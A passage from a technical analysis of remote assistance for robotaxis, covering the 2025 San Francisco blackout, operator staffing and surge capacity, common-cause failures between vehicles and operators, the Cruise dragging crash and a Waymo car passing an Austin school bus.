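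- **5:14 p.m.** Dispatchers send out an ambulance, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way. City staff call Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrives 40 minutes late.
- **5:32 p.m.** Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units. A dispatcher who calls the hotline is still on hold at 5:53.
- **About 5:55 p.m.** Waymo suspends its service and steps up efforts to park its cars or recall them to the depot.
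- **6 to 8 p.m.** The city receives more reports about the cars than at any other time that day.

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask that the cars be taken off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The blackout had overloaded both the remote agents and the hotline, so the cars couldn't get answers and the people who knew which cars were in the way couldn't reach Waymo.

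*Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reported that Waymo at first withheld the number of stoppages as a trade secret. Waymo published it three weeks later, and it showed that its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes this as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but many cars stopped more than once. In over 96 percent of cases, the car later drove on by itself. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases.

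Neither number measures how many cars got in somebody's way. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops and that some of the retrieved cars had parked out of traffic, but the city says its own records miss many incidents because staff were too busy to write them down.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* attributes the delays during the power outage to a "concentrated spike" in cars' requests for human confirmation. The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment and hadn't adapted them to a much larger fleet. Its cars still drove through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

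This explanation is probably correct but incomplete, because the car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the surge. Spread over the six hours before Waymo suspended service, 7,000 crossings come to about 20 a minute. Even if every crossing had needed a confirmation, 70 agents taking 30 seconds each could have kept up easily. So the requests must have been much more tightly bunched, the answers much slower, or the available agents far fewer than in this calculation. Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of requests or the waiting times.

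Poor queue management could also have contributed. Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that weak systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so an agent could not get the second car in a line moving until someone had moved the first.

Koopman told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure", apparently not a software fault, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. The timeline supports his view that Waymo should have suspended service sooner. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo told city supervisors that it had wanted riders to reach their destinations and that the power company's repair estimates had been too optimistic. Wanting riders to reach their destinations justifies finishing trips already under way,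 but not accepting new ones. Koopman's distinction between management and software is less convincing, because the software kept cars waiting at junctions for answers to their requests for help.

An average ratio of one agent to 43 vehicles is a poor guide to such an evening, because the blackout made hundreds of cars need the same help at the same time. An average failure rate has a similar weakness. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 dangerous stops a year, 1,000 of them during one blackout. Operators fail to respond in time to 2 percent of stops on ordinary days and 80 percent during the blackout. The failure rate for the year is 9.8 percent, though a developer that measured only ordinary days would report 2 percent. The yearly rate is just within the 0.1 that process plants usually claim, but more than four-fifths of the failures happen on a single evening, when ambulances are also busiest.

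### How many machines one person can handle

The number of operators needed per vehicle depends first on what the operators do. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that remote truck driving needed about 0.6 operators per vehicle to keep queues close to zero. That is roughly 26 times as many operators per vehicle as Waymo uses to give advice.

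An operator who helps only occasionally can serve more machines, but requests will sometimes overlap even when the average workload is light. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much human help a single robot arm needed while learning various tasks, and estimated that ten such robots would keep one operator busy between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of the time. It notes that these averages do not limit how many alerts can occur at once. At 30.8 percent, if the robots needed help independently, about a quarter of requests would arrive while another robot already needed the operator.

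A delay does little harm when the machine is a robot arm. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided four arms in parallel, which cut the operator time for 20 tasks from a maximum of 100 minutes to 25. The arms succeeded slightly less often and took slightly longer to plan. That trade-off might be acceptable in a warehouse, but a safety case for a car would have to account for the extra failures.

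Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested a setup closer to a robotaxi control room. They asked 23 people to guide between one and four simulated cars through roadworks, with all the requests arriving together and two minutes to resolve them. Participants could handle several requests, but they performed worse when they did, and pilot tests had already shown that four at once was highly demanding. The participants had no professional background in remote operation, so trained staff might do better, but the simulation left out network delay, which would make the job harder.

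The number of requests that participants resolved also depended on the interface, and was lowest when they had to draw the car's path with a mouse. They preferred choosing from paths that the software offered, which also took fewer inputs. A developer can therefore shorten its queue of requests by improving the interface as well as by hiring more operators.

Switching between vehicles takes time because the agent has to understand each new scene. Suppose the agent spends 10 of the 30 seconds in Waymo's hypothetical request doing this. If every request is interrupted once and the agent has to repeat those 10 seconds, 70 agents can handle 105 requests a minute instead of 140. The control room could therefore lose a quarter of its capacity during a surge, when interruptions are most likely.

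Dividing the work can limit switching. In *HELP* (2026), two people supervise twelve robots during training. One stays on the floor to watch and reset the robots, while the other takes control through a virtual-reality headset when a robot needs help. This division wouldn't transfer easily to a robotaxi fleet, which has nobody standing beside each car.

Too little work also causes problems. Patel and Pinciroli (2019), in *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, describe an "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who supervise robots perform worse because they are less engaged and less aware of the situation. An assistant who only answers requests has this problem at the start of each one, because they haven't been following what led up to it.

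Fatigue is hard to study in short experiments. Colley and colleagues' sessions lasted 80 minutes on average, too short to show how someone performs seven hours into a night shift. A developer has better data in its own logs. It can compare response times and mistakes at the start and end of shifts, and check whether agents who have just worked through a surge need a break before they return to the queue.

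### Preparing for a surge

A developer can work out how large a surge its operators can absorb:

vehicles that can ask at once = free operators × deadline / handling time

If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 free agents can serve 280 vehicles within a two-minute deadline. Serving all 829 cars from the blackout in that time would require 208 free agents, and a burst of 1,500 requests would require 375.

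Reserve staff on that scale would have almost nothing to do on most days. The robotics researcher Missy Cummings nevertheless wants the US government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reported. Keeping staff on call at home would be cheaper, but would help only with dangers that last longer than staff take to log in. Spreading agents across several places also helps. Waymo's agents work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, so a power cut in San Francisco doesn't stop them from working.

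Reducing requests costs less than adding agents. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context at dark signals and reduces the number of confirmation requests. But each avoided request also removes a human check. If a safety case relied on that check, the developer must show that the cars cross dark junctions just as safely without it.

With **triage**, agents answer the most dangerous requests first. Suppose that 100 of 1,500 waiting cars are blocking traffic. If agents answer in random order, those 100 wait more than five minutes on average, but if they go to the front, all of them get an answer within about a minute. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the supervisors that it had created a triage system. Such a system has to identify which cars are in the way, and a car may not detect that it is blocking an ambulance. Dispatchers can report the blockage through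 the hotline, so the hotline has to keep working during a surge. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that Waymo has since promised a line that is always open during large events.

A **smaller active fleet** limits the size of a surge. The developer could cap the number of cars in any area that shares a power supply or mobile network, or tie the cap to the number of agents on duty. A cap matters most when a service is growing quickly. According to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026), Waymo provided over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 and more than half a million by November, so its February staffing ratio may already be out of date. San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and to have companies test them in exercises with local agencies.

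**Suspending service** is the last resort, and it works slowly. The city's reports peaked after Waymo had stopped offering rides, because the cars were still on the street. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals so that it can react sooner. The alert's threshold has to be low, because a car that passes six dark junctions on its way to the depot may send six more requests.

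## Failures the robot and its remote operator share

A control room can fail at the same moment as the robot, even when an operator is free and the connection is perfect. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables two safeguards that were treated as independent in the safety case. Process plants do not count an operator as a safeguard if the operator's only alarm comes from the gauge that failed. A remote operator often depends on the robot in the same way, because the robot's cameras supply the picture and its software triggers the requests for help.

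### Hazards that produce no request

Suppose a fleet has 100 dangerous events a year and its operators fail in 10 percent of the cases they handle. If the robots ask for help every time, 10 events end in harm. If they ask in only half of the events, nobody deals with the other 50 and the operators fail in 5 of those they handle, so 55 end in harm. Operators who never made a mistake would reduce that number only to 50.

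Koopman argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025) that many robotaxi incidents happen because the car did not detect that it needed to ask for remote help. Robotaxis from two companies have had trouble with freshly poured concrete, which a person watching would probably have recognised, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian without first waiting for remote help. Koopman doesn't count such incidents, so their share of all robotaxi incidents could be anywhere from a fifth to nearly all.

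Developers don't publish the share of hazards that produce a request for remote help. They can't calculate it from their request logs, because a hazard that the software missed leaves no entry there. A developer would have to search its driving records for collisions and near misses, then count how many came after a request.

### Hazards that neither can see

Asking a remote operator for help doesn't help much if the operator's screen is missing the same information as the software. Zoox's letter to Senator Markey describes a tool that lets its remote staff "see what the ADS sees". The tool helps them understand why a car has stopped, but mud on a lens blocks the operator's view as well as the software's.

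*Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* (Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues, 2024) traces such failures with fault trees, which work back from an accident to the events that could cause it. In the paper's model fleet, remote operators watch the vehicles continuously as a second line of defence. An operator can still fail to notice a problem if the sensor data is faulty or a self-diagnosis module misses a fault. Some faults, such as a broken brake light, may have no sensor to detect them.

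Now suppose that 30 percent of requests involve something invisible to both the robot and the operator. A car might ask for a way around a parked van, for example, while the van hides a cyclist from every camera. The operator fails in all of these cases and in 10 percent of the rest:

0.30 + (0.70 × 0.10) = 0.37

The operator's failure rate has almost quadrupled, though the operator is no less skilled. Of the 50 events that produce a request, 18.5 now end in harm. The 50 that produce no request also end in harm, bringing the total to about 68 of the original 100.

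Operators also miss things that the cameras do show. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) cites a 2001 experiment in which remote observers watching video were poor at identifying objects and keeping their bearings.

Fog affects both the robot's cameras and its remote operator. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026), 37 people helped a simulated shuttle turn left across traffic at a busy junction by picking a gap and pressing a button. When fog cut visibility to 25 metres, they caused more collisions and left less distance to oncoming vehicles. Robots probably also send more requests for help in fog, so a safety case can't use an operator's error rate in clear weather as the error rate on real requests.

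### Questions and labels that steer the answer

A robot's software can also pass on a mistake through the way it presents the scene. An operator who receives the question "Can I pass this van?" from a car may check the width of the gap and overlook a fire hose lying across it. The question "What is in the way?" would encourage the operator to look at more of the scene. At May Mobility and Motional, the vehicle proposes a plan that the operator can approve, which saves time but makes agreement the easiest response.

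Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, measured how closely people follow a vehicle's own account of whether it needs help. Their 24 participants monitored three to nine simulated vehicles and decided which ones to help. They helped 92 percent of the time when a vehicle asked and left it alone 94 percent of the time when it didn't. Most of the stops needed no help, so leaving the vehicle alone was often correct. Still, the second figure suggests that people who monitor vehicles continuously may wait for the vehicle to ask.

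A more worrying result involved an amber border that appeared around the video when a vehicle had stood still for 10 seconds. Participants had learned that it meant the stop was probably temporary. They intervened less often when the border appeared, both when the vehicle was fine and when it was in a situation designed to prompt an intervention. Bogg and Birrell had expected the border to help people notice stuck vehicles. The events without the border always came last in a trial, which might explain part of the difference.

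In Schrank and colleagues' experiment, drawing accurate boxes around detected objects, based on simulated sensor data, brought participants' performance in fog close to its level in clear weather. Participants took longer to decide but had fewer collisions. The experiment did not test wrong or missing boxes, so it can't show what happens when the software fails to detect a cyclist and the operator trusts the boxes.

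de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024), in *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, did test faulty boxes, on people counting objects in images. Badly placed boxes made no significant difference to accuracy, but missing and false ones did. Visual cues can also lead people to stop searching too early, according to *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*. In a driving simulator with 20 participants, *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (2022) found that the effect of highlighting depended heavily on the type of object and the density of traffic. A developer therefore can't take one figure for the effect of labels from the research and apply it to every street.

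*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes the model's attention and the operator's as two gates in series. An AI model with a narrow task may leave out a danger it could otherwise have reported, and an operator who trusts the model is then less likely to look for it. The argument draws partly on research showing that clinicians sometimes defer to incorrect automated advice. The argument fits the evidence on missing boxes, but nobody in these experiments was a professional robotaxi operator.

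### One outage, two lost safeguards

The shuttle in Schrank and colleagues' scenario normally learns by radio whether its traffic light is green. It needs a remote operator because the signal has failed. If one mobile network carried the signal data and the request for help, an outage would remove both the shuttle's usual safeguard and its backup.

A link's average availability doesn't show how often it fails when the operator is needed. Suppose a link is down 1 percent of the time, mostly during storms, which also cause flooding and power cuts. If 10 of the fleet's 100 dangerous events happen during those outages, the link is down for 10 percent of them. A safety case that used the 1 percent figure would understate the failure rate by a factor of ten. Ma and colleagues' fault tree also includes the case where the vehicle's self-diagnosis doesn't detect that the link has failed.

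### The beta-factor method

Engineers have a standard way to include shared causes in a calculation, although Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, point out that the field still has no generally accepted definition of a common-cause failure. The beta-factor method splits a component's failures into two parts, as ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains. A fraction β comes from causes that disable the other component as well, and the remaining 1 − β is independent. For two similar safeguards that each fail with probability *p*:

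chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If the robot and its remote operator each fail one time in ten and their failures share no causes, both fail one time in 100. If β, the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, is 0.1, the probability that both fail is 0.01 from shared causes plus 0.0081 from independent failures. The total is 0.0181, nearly twice as high. exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems* gives the ranges for β in the functional safety standard IEC 61508 as 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics and 0.01 to 0.1 for field equipment.

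Those ranges are far too low for a robot and an operator who share cameras. In the earlier example, 0.30 of the operator's failure rate of 0.37 came from hazards that neither could see, which corresponds to a β of about 0.8. If the robot and the operator each failed 10 times in 100 with that β, they would fail together about 8 times in 100. A safety case that multiplied the two rates would put the figure at 1 in 100.

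The beta factor method suits two identical valves better than it suits a computer and a person, who fail at different rates and for different reasons. For a remote operator, it is clearer to measure directly how often the operator fails in cases where the robot has already failed. The theory behind the method is still useful for finding remedies. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022), which adapts the method for software, describes a common-cause failure as a shared cause plus a coupling mechanism. Mud on the lens is a cause, and the coupling is that the robot and the operator both rely on that lens. A developer can remove the cause by cleaning the lens, or remove the coupling by giving the operator a separate one.

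### What independence costs

These invented figures compare some possible improvements, starting from the fleet in which about 68 events end in harm:

| Change | Hazards that produce a request | Operator's failure rate | Harmful events left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.37 | 68.5 |
| Training halves operators' own errors | 50% | 0.335 | 66.8 |
| Separate cameras cut shared blind spots from 30% to 10% of requests | 50% | 0.19 | 59.5 |
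| Independent triggers catch 20 more events | 70% | 0.37 | 55.9 |
| Separate cameras and independent triggers | 70% | 0.19 | 43.3 |

Better training helps least because operators' own errors cause only a few of the failures. Even in the last row, the number of events is far from the 10 that the simple claim implied.

**Raw video** is the simplest remedy for misleading labels. An operator could answer from the plain image before seeing the software's boxes. This takes longer, and in fog the operator would first have to answer without help that Schrank and colleagues found valuable. Another option is to highlight everything that might matter, whether or not the software classifies it as dangerous. In *Errors in visual search*, people looking for a letter T among Ls missed fewer faint targets when a cue marked the position of every letter, but an earlier study found that such cues slowed the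 search.

Raw video also uses more bandwidth than video that software has recoloured by type of object. *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* tested how people perceive such recoloured scenes. If the software coloured a pedestrian as road, an operator watching only the recoloured video would have no original image in which to find the mistake.

**Separate cameras** can give the operator a view when the robot's own cameras are dirty, broken or blocked, as long as the two sets don't share a power supply or processor. Roadside cameras can show what is behind a parked van, but a city would have to install and maintain them, so they make most sense at difficult junctions. More views aren't always better. Mutzenich (2022) found that remote operators had worse awareness of a scene when they had a rear-view feed.

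The extra information can also come through touch. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people wore a vest that vibrated to indicate where hazards were. They rated their awareness higher with the vest and no screens than with video alone. These ratings may reflect how confident they felt more than how well they detected hazards, and a vest that relied on the robot's own software would not vibrate for any hazard the software missed.

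**Independent triggers** call the operator even if the driving software hasn't detected a problem. They include a passenger's help button, an impact sensor, a phone call from the police and a timer that reports any car standing still for too long. They mostly catch problems that develop slowly or involve a stationary car, but those are also the problems that leave a remote operator enough time to help.

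Triggers that alert the operator can also raise false alarms. Suppose a trigger catches 20 real dangers a year and raises 20,000 false alarms. At 30 seconds each, the false alarms take only 167 hours of work, but about 999 in every 1,000 alarms are false, and operators may learn to dismiss them. Timers have a similar drawback. Bogg and Birrell found that the longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to intervene, whether or not it needed help. Koopman warns of the opposite danger, that a company will discourage requests that would have prevented harm if it judges its software by how rarely the software asks for help.

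**Continuous monitoring** needs no trigger, but it takes a lot of people. If one person could watch nine cars, the most that Bogg and Birrell tested, a fleet of 3,000 would need 333 monitors on duty. Waymo had about 70 agents for a fleet of that size. The review *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* reports that some commercial models have one person supervising more than 30 vehicles. At 30 vehicles per person, the same fleet would need 100 monitors, and each would have about two seconds per minute for each vehicle.

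People who monitor autonomous systems can't do much else at the same time. *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) found that performance, measured by missed alerts, fell by more than 25 percent when people combined monitoring with remote driving, and it advises against doing both. In the first study in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), five experienced operators needed an average of five minutes to check each drone against a paper checklist, and found the work exhausting within an hour. After a redesign added status indicators, they spotted most faults within about five seconds, but they were no quicker to notice that a drone had left its route, which had taken three minutes on average before the redesign.

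### Different judgement from the same images

Developers can reply that an operator who sees the same camera feed as the software won't necessarily make the same mistake. Software may fail to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing who is obvious to any human looking at the same picture. The reply is right about such cases, which are the best reason to employ remote operators. The calculation already accounts for them, since the operator succeeds nine times out of ten in the 70 percent of requests where the hazard is visible.

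A remote operator's judgement can differ from the software's, but that doesn't help if a cyclist isn't in the image or nobody is looking at it. The difference may also shrink when the software's labels are on the screen. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants judged an AI system that had missed people near railway tracks. In some image sequences, the missed people were also hard for humans to see. An operator is much less likely to correct a miss like that than one where the person is in plain view.

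A developer can measure how often operators repeat its software's mistakes by showing them scenes that the software got wrong. Suppose operators misjudge 5 percent of all scenes but 25 percent of the scenes the software got wrong. The safety case should use the 25 percent figure, because those are the scenes in which the operator has to correct the software.

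## Remote assistance in the Cruise dragging crash and the Austin school bus case

A remote operator can make a safe situation dangerous by giving a car the wrong answer. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a Waymo agent's mistake sent a stopped car past a school bus that was picking up children. Remote operators can also be too late to help. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road before the company's remote staff could intervene.

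### Nine seconds in San Francisco

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a Cruise car with no passengers and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, and Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged their timelines. The times here count from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian:

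| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk beyond the junction, against the signal |
| −4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is 21.5 feet from the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car's software commands it to brake and steer right |
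| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again with her underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect, by Koopman's account |
| 5.8 s | The software detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

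Stanford CIS (2024) cautioned that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its published analysis is heavily redacted. The timings are probably sound, though, because they come largely from data the car recorded and because Koopman, who criticises Cruise severely, relies on them.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. It calculated that the car would have missed her if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, but few people react that fast.

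The dragging had a separate cause. After a collision, Cruise's software used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to work out which side of the car had been hit, then chose a response. The pedestrian was so close to the front of the car that its lidar (laser) sensors could detect only one raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side. As a result, it chose to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

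The car was already in the outermost lane and should have been able to stay there. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and drove on.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so the crash involved the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers. One of the car's side cameras showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout the dragging, but the software never classified or tracked them. A person looking at that image would probably have understood what it showed.

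### Could remote staff have prevented the dragging?

Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Arizona, and nobody was supervising the car continuously. Accounts differ on when the assistants connected. Koopman says they connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still moving. Two weeks after the crash, Cruise told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that they were connected when the car moved forward but gave no input until it had stopped for good. Cruise's chief operating officer wrote the morning after the crash, in a message that Luu transcribed, that the car had moved one or two car lengths before they connected.

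All of these times are too late to prevent the dragging. The car paused for only about 0.05 seconds before moving off. A message from one of Waymo's cars typically takes three times as long just to reach a control centre in the United States.

The staff may not have been watching live video. According to notes from Cruise's internal interviews, one operator saw the pedestrian land on the hood and could "see and hear the bumps". This happened at impact, before anybody had connected, so the operator must have been watching a recording or a delayed feed. The car did send a three-second clip within seconds of the collision. Another operator saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel couldn't question either of them, because one declined and the other didn't reply.

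A remote operator who had a stop button and had been watching only this car all along might have done better. Exponent estimates that a driver takes about 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. If sending the video and returning the command took another 0.3 seconds, an operator who reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian could have got a stop command to the Cruise car between 0.6 seconds before it hit her and 0.4 seconds after. That would have been too late to avoid hitting her but early enough to keep the car from moving off again, provided that the command overrode the pullover.

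Continuous supervision might have prevented the dragging, although some supervisors would have missed a collision in the next lane. Koopman makes a similar argument for a safety supervisor inside the car. Either arrangement takes far more staff than remote assistance, but assistants who join only when a car calls had no chance to prevent the dragging.

Remote assistants might have been able to help if the car had dragged the pedestrian farther. It stopped after 20 feet because the pedestrian's legs were interfering with a wheel. Otherwise it could have continued for up to 100 feet while searching for a place to stop, which takes about 9 seconds at 7.7 mph. An assistant who connected within five seconds and could command a stop might have stopped it sooner. Koopman suggests that a remote driver who joins in the middle of an emergency may need 45 seconds or a minute to understand the situation.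 But an assistant may need less time, because pressing a stop button takes less understanding than driving.

Remote Assistance could not have caused the car to pull over by mislabelling the crash, because the car moved before anyone could have characterised it. One passage in the Quinn Emanuel report nevertheless seems to put some of the blame on the remote staff. It describes an answer Cruise prepared for regulators, which said the car pulled over because Remote Assistance had characterised the crash as a "minor collision". The meeting notes that Luu transcribed don't mention Remote Assistance at this point and attribute the label to collision detection, which fits Exponent's account.

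### Staying put after a collision

Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote assistance before moving. He suspects that Cruise designed its cars to clear the road quickly because of criticism for blocking traffic. That criticism was fair, and a stopped car can endanger people, as the blocked ambulances in San Francisco showed. But the case for staying stopped is much stronger when a car has just hit something it can't identify.

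The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because of the car's behaviour and partly because Cruise hadn't told it about the dragging. Cruise then paused driverless service in all its markets. In November 2023, it recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond to a collision. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that with the new software the car would have stayed stopped in this crash.

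Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). It also paid the pedestrian more than $8 million, according to a news report cited in Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

A safety case should credit this remedy to the software, because a car that stays put after a collision is equally safe for the person underneath whether a remote assistant connects in five seconds or fifty. The assistant matters later, when somebody has to call for help and decide whether the car can move.

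A bystander phoned 911 about two minutes after the crash, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever contacted the city's dispatchers. When emergency responders arrived several minutes later, they had to ask a remote assistant, through the car, to keep the vehicle where it was. This was useful because another movement could have injured the pedestrian further.

Remote assistance after a crash went better in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a nine-year-old who had come out between stopped cars near a school. The car stayed in its lane. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child had already walked to the side of the road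 and reported minor injuries.

This collision developed far too quickly for the agent to prevent it. But a developer could claim some credit for making injuries less severe if its agents' calls reliably get an ambulance to badly injured people sooner than bystanders would. One call for a child who didn't need an ambulance isn't evidence of that, though the response did follow the right order: the car stopped, a person found out what had happened, and only then did the car move.

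### The answer from Michigan

A car that waits for a person's answer before moving depends on that answer being right. Eleven days before the Santa Monica collision, another agent in Novi gave a car the wrong answer.

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. It had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened next:

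1. The Waymo car sent its remote assistants a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
2. Another car passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
3. The agent in Novi answered "No".
4. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same.

Nobody was hurt. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers. The Waymo car is the only one known to have stopped and then continued because of somebody else's mistake.

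Most of the usual difficulties of remote work were absent. It was daylight on a clear, dry morning, the link worked, and an agent was available. The car was standing still and could have waited until the bus drove away, so there was no collision to prevent within seconds. Of the six steps that remote help depends on, only the operator's judgement clearly failed.

The NTSB hasn't explained the agent's answer, but the wording of the question may have contributed to it. The question asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" to either part released the car, and the reply didn't show which part the agent meant. The other traffic may also have misled the agent, since four cars had driven past the bus as if they didn't have to stop. Both explanations are speculation until the NTSB publishes more. Its March 2026 account is preliminary, and Koopman,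 in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Waymo's software can reject bad advice, but that protection is weak in a case like this. In Austin the software requested help with a question it couldn't resolve itself, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

### Software errors and human errors look alike from the bus

The January event was one of many in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, and in December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles for a software update. The update was meant to fix a defect that could make a car pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo had finished installing it on November 17, 2025, eight weeks before the car in Austin passed the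 bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Waymo's software update was adequate, because most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

A camera on the bus records the car stopping, waiting and driving past, whether the software or a remote agent decided that it could go. The two errors need different remedies. Better recognition of stop arms would correct the software and might reduce the number of questions sent to agents, but agents could still answer the remaining ones incorrectly. Better training for agents wouldn't help when a car drives on without asking. NHTSA will therefore need to know how many of the later incidents followed an agent's answer, and for that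 it needs the record of each request as well as the video.

Waymo's request log might not reveal the error by itself. A count of answered requests would include the agent's "No" as a success, just as a record of connection times would include the Cruise crash as a fast response. Koopman notes that the reports come mainly from Austin because buses there carry enforcement cameras. A developer that relies on its own logs could miss the same mistake in a city where buses lack these cameras. The developer would need to check a sample of its agents' answers against the recorded video, including answers that drew no complaint.

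The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off students, and Waymo refused. Koopman also suggests using online tracking software to avoid the buses, or putting safety drivers in the cars. Stopping service or avoiding the buses would lower the risk without depending on a remote agent's judgement, but would somewhat inconvenience Waymo's passengers.

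### Subtracting the harm

How much risk the agent's answer added depends on what the car would have done without it. The answer created all of the danger if the car would otherwise have waited for the bus to leave, but it made little difference if the software would soon have driven on anyway. The second case is possible because Waymo has said that its software often resolves a question before an agent replies. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't establish which would have happened.

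The same comparison applies to a whole fleet. Suppose that stopped cars ask 100,000 times a year whether they can go, and that the right answer is "no" in 5,000 cases. Agents wrongly send the car on in 2 percent of those, which makes 100 dangerous departures. If one in 50 ends in a collision, that is 2 collisions a year. Here is how the agents compare with two kinds of software, each left to decide alone:

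| Without an answer, the software | Collisions without agents | Collisions with agents | Effect of the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the car waiting | 0 | 2 | 2 more |
| Wrongly drives on in 6% of the 5,000 cases | 6 | 2 | 4 fewer |

The agents are equally skilled in both rows. With the more cautious software they add risk, even though they're right 98 percent of the time when it matters. A developer therefore can't present its agents' accuracy as a risk reduction without also showing what its cars do when no agent answers.

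This comparison may be unfair, because a car that waits indefinitely isn't safe either. Some of those cars will be stopped in live lanes until somebody gets them moving. Suppose the cautious fleet's agents prevent 3 collisions a year by clearing such cars. After subtracting the 2 collisions their errors cause, their net effect is 3 − 2 = 1 collision prevented. A safety case that counted only the 3 prevented collisions would overstate the agents' net benefit by a factor of three. If their error rate rose from 2 percent to 4, they would cause more collisions than they prevented.

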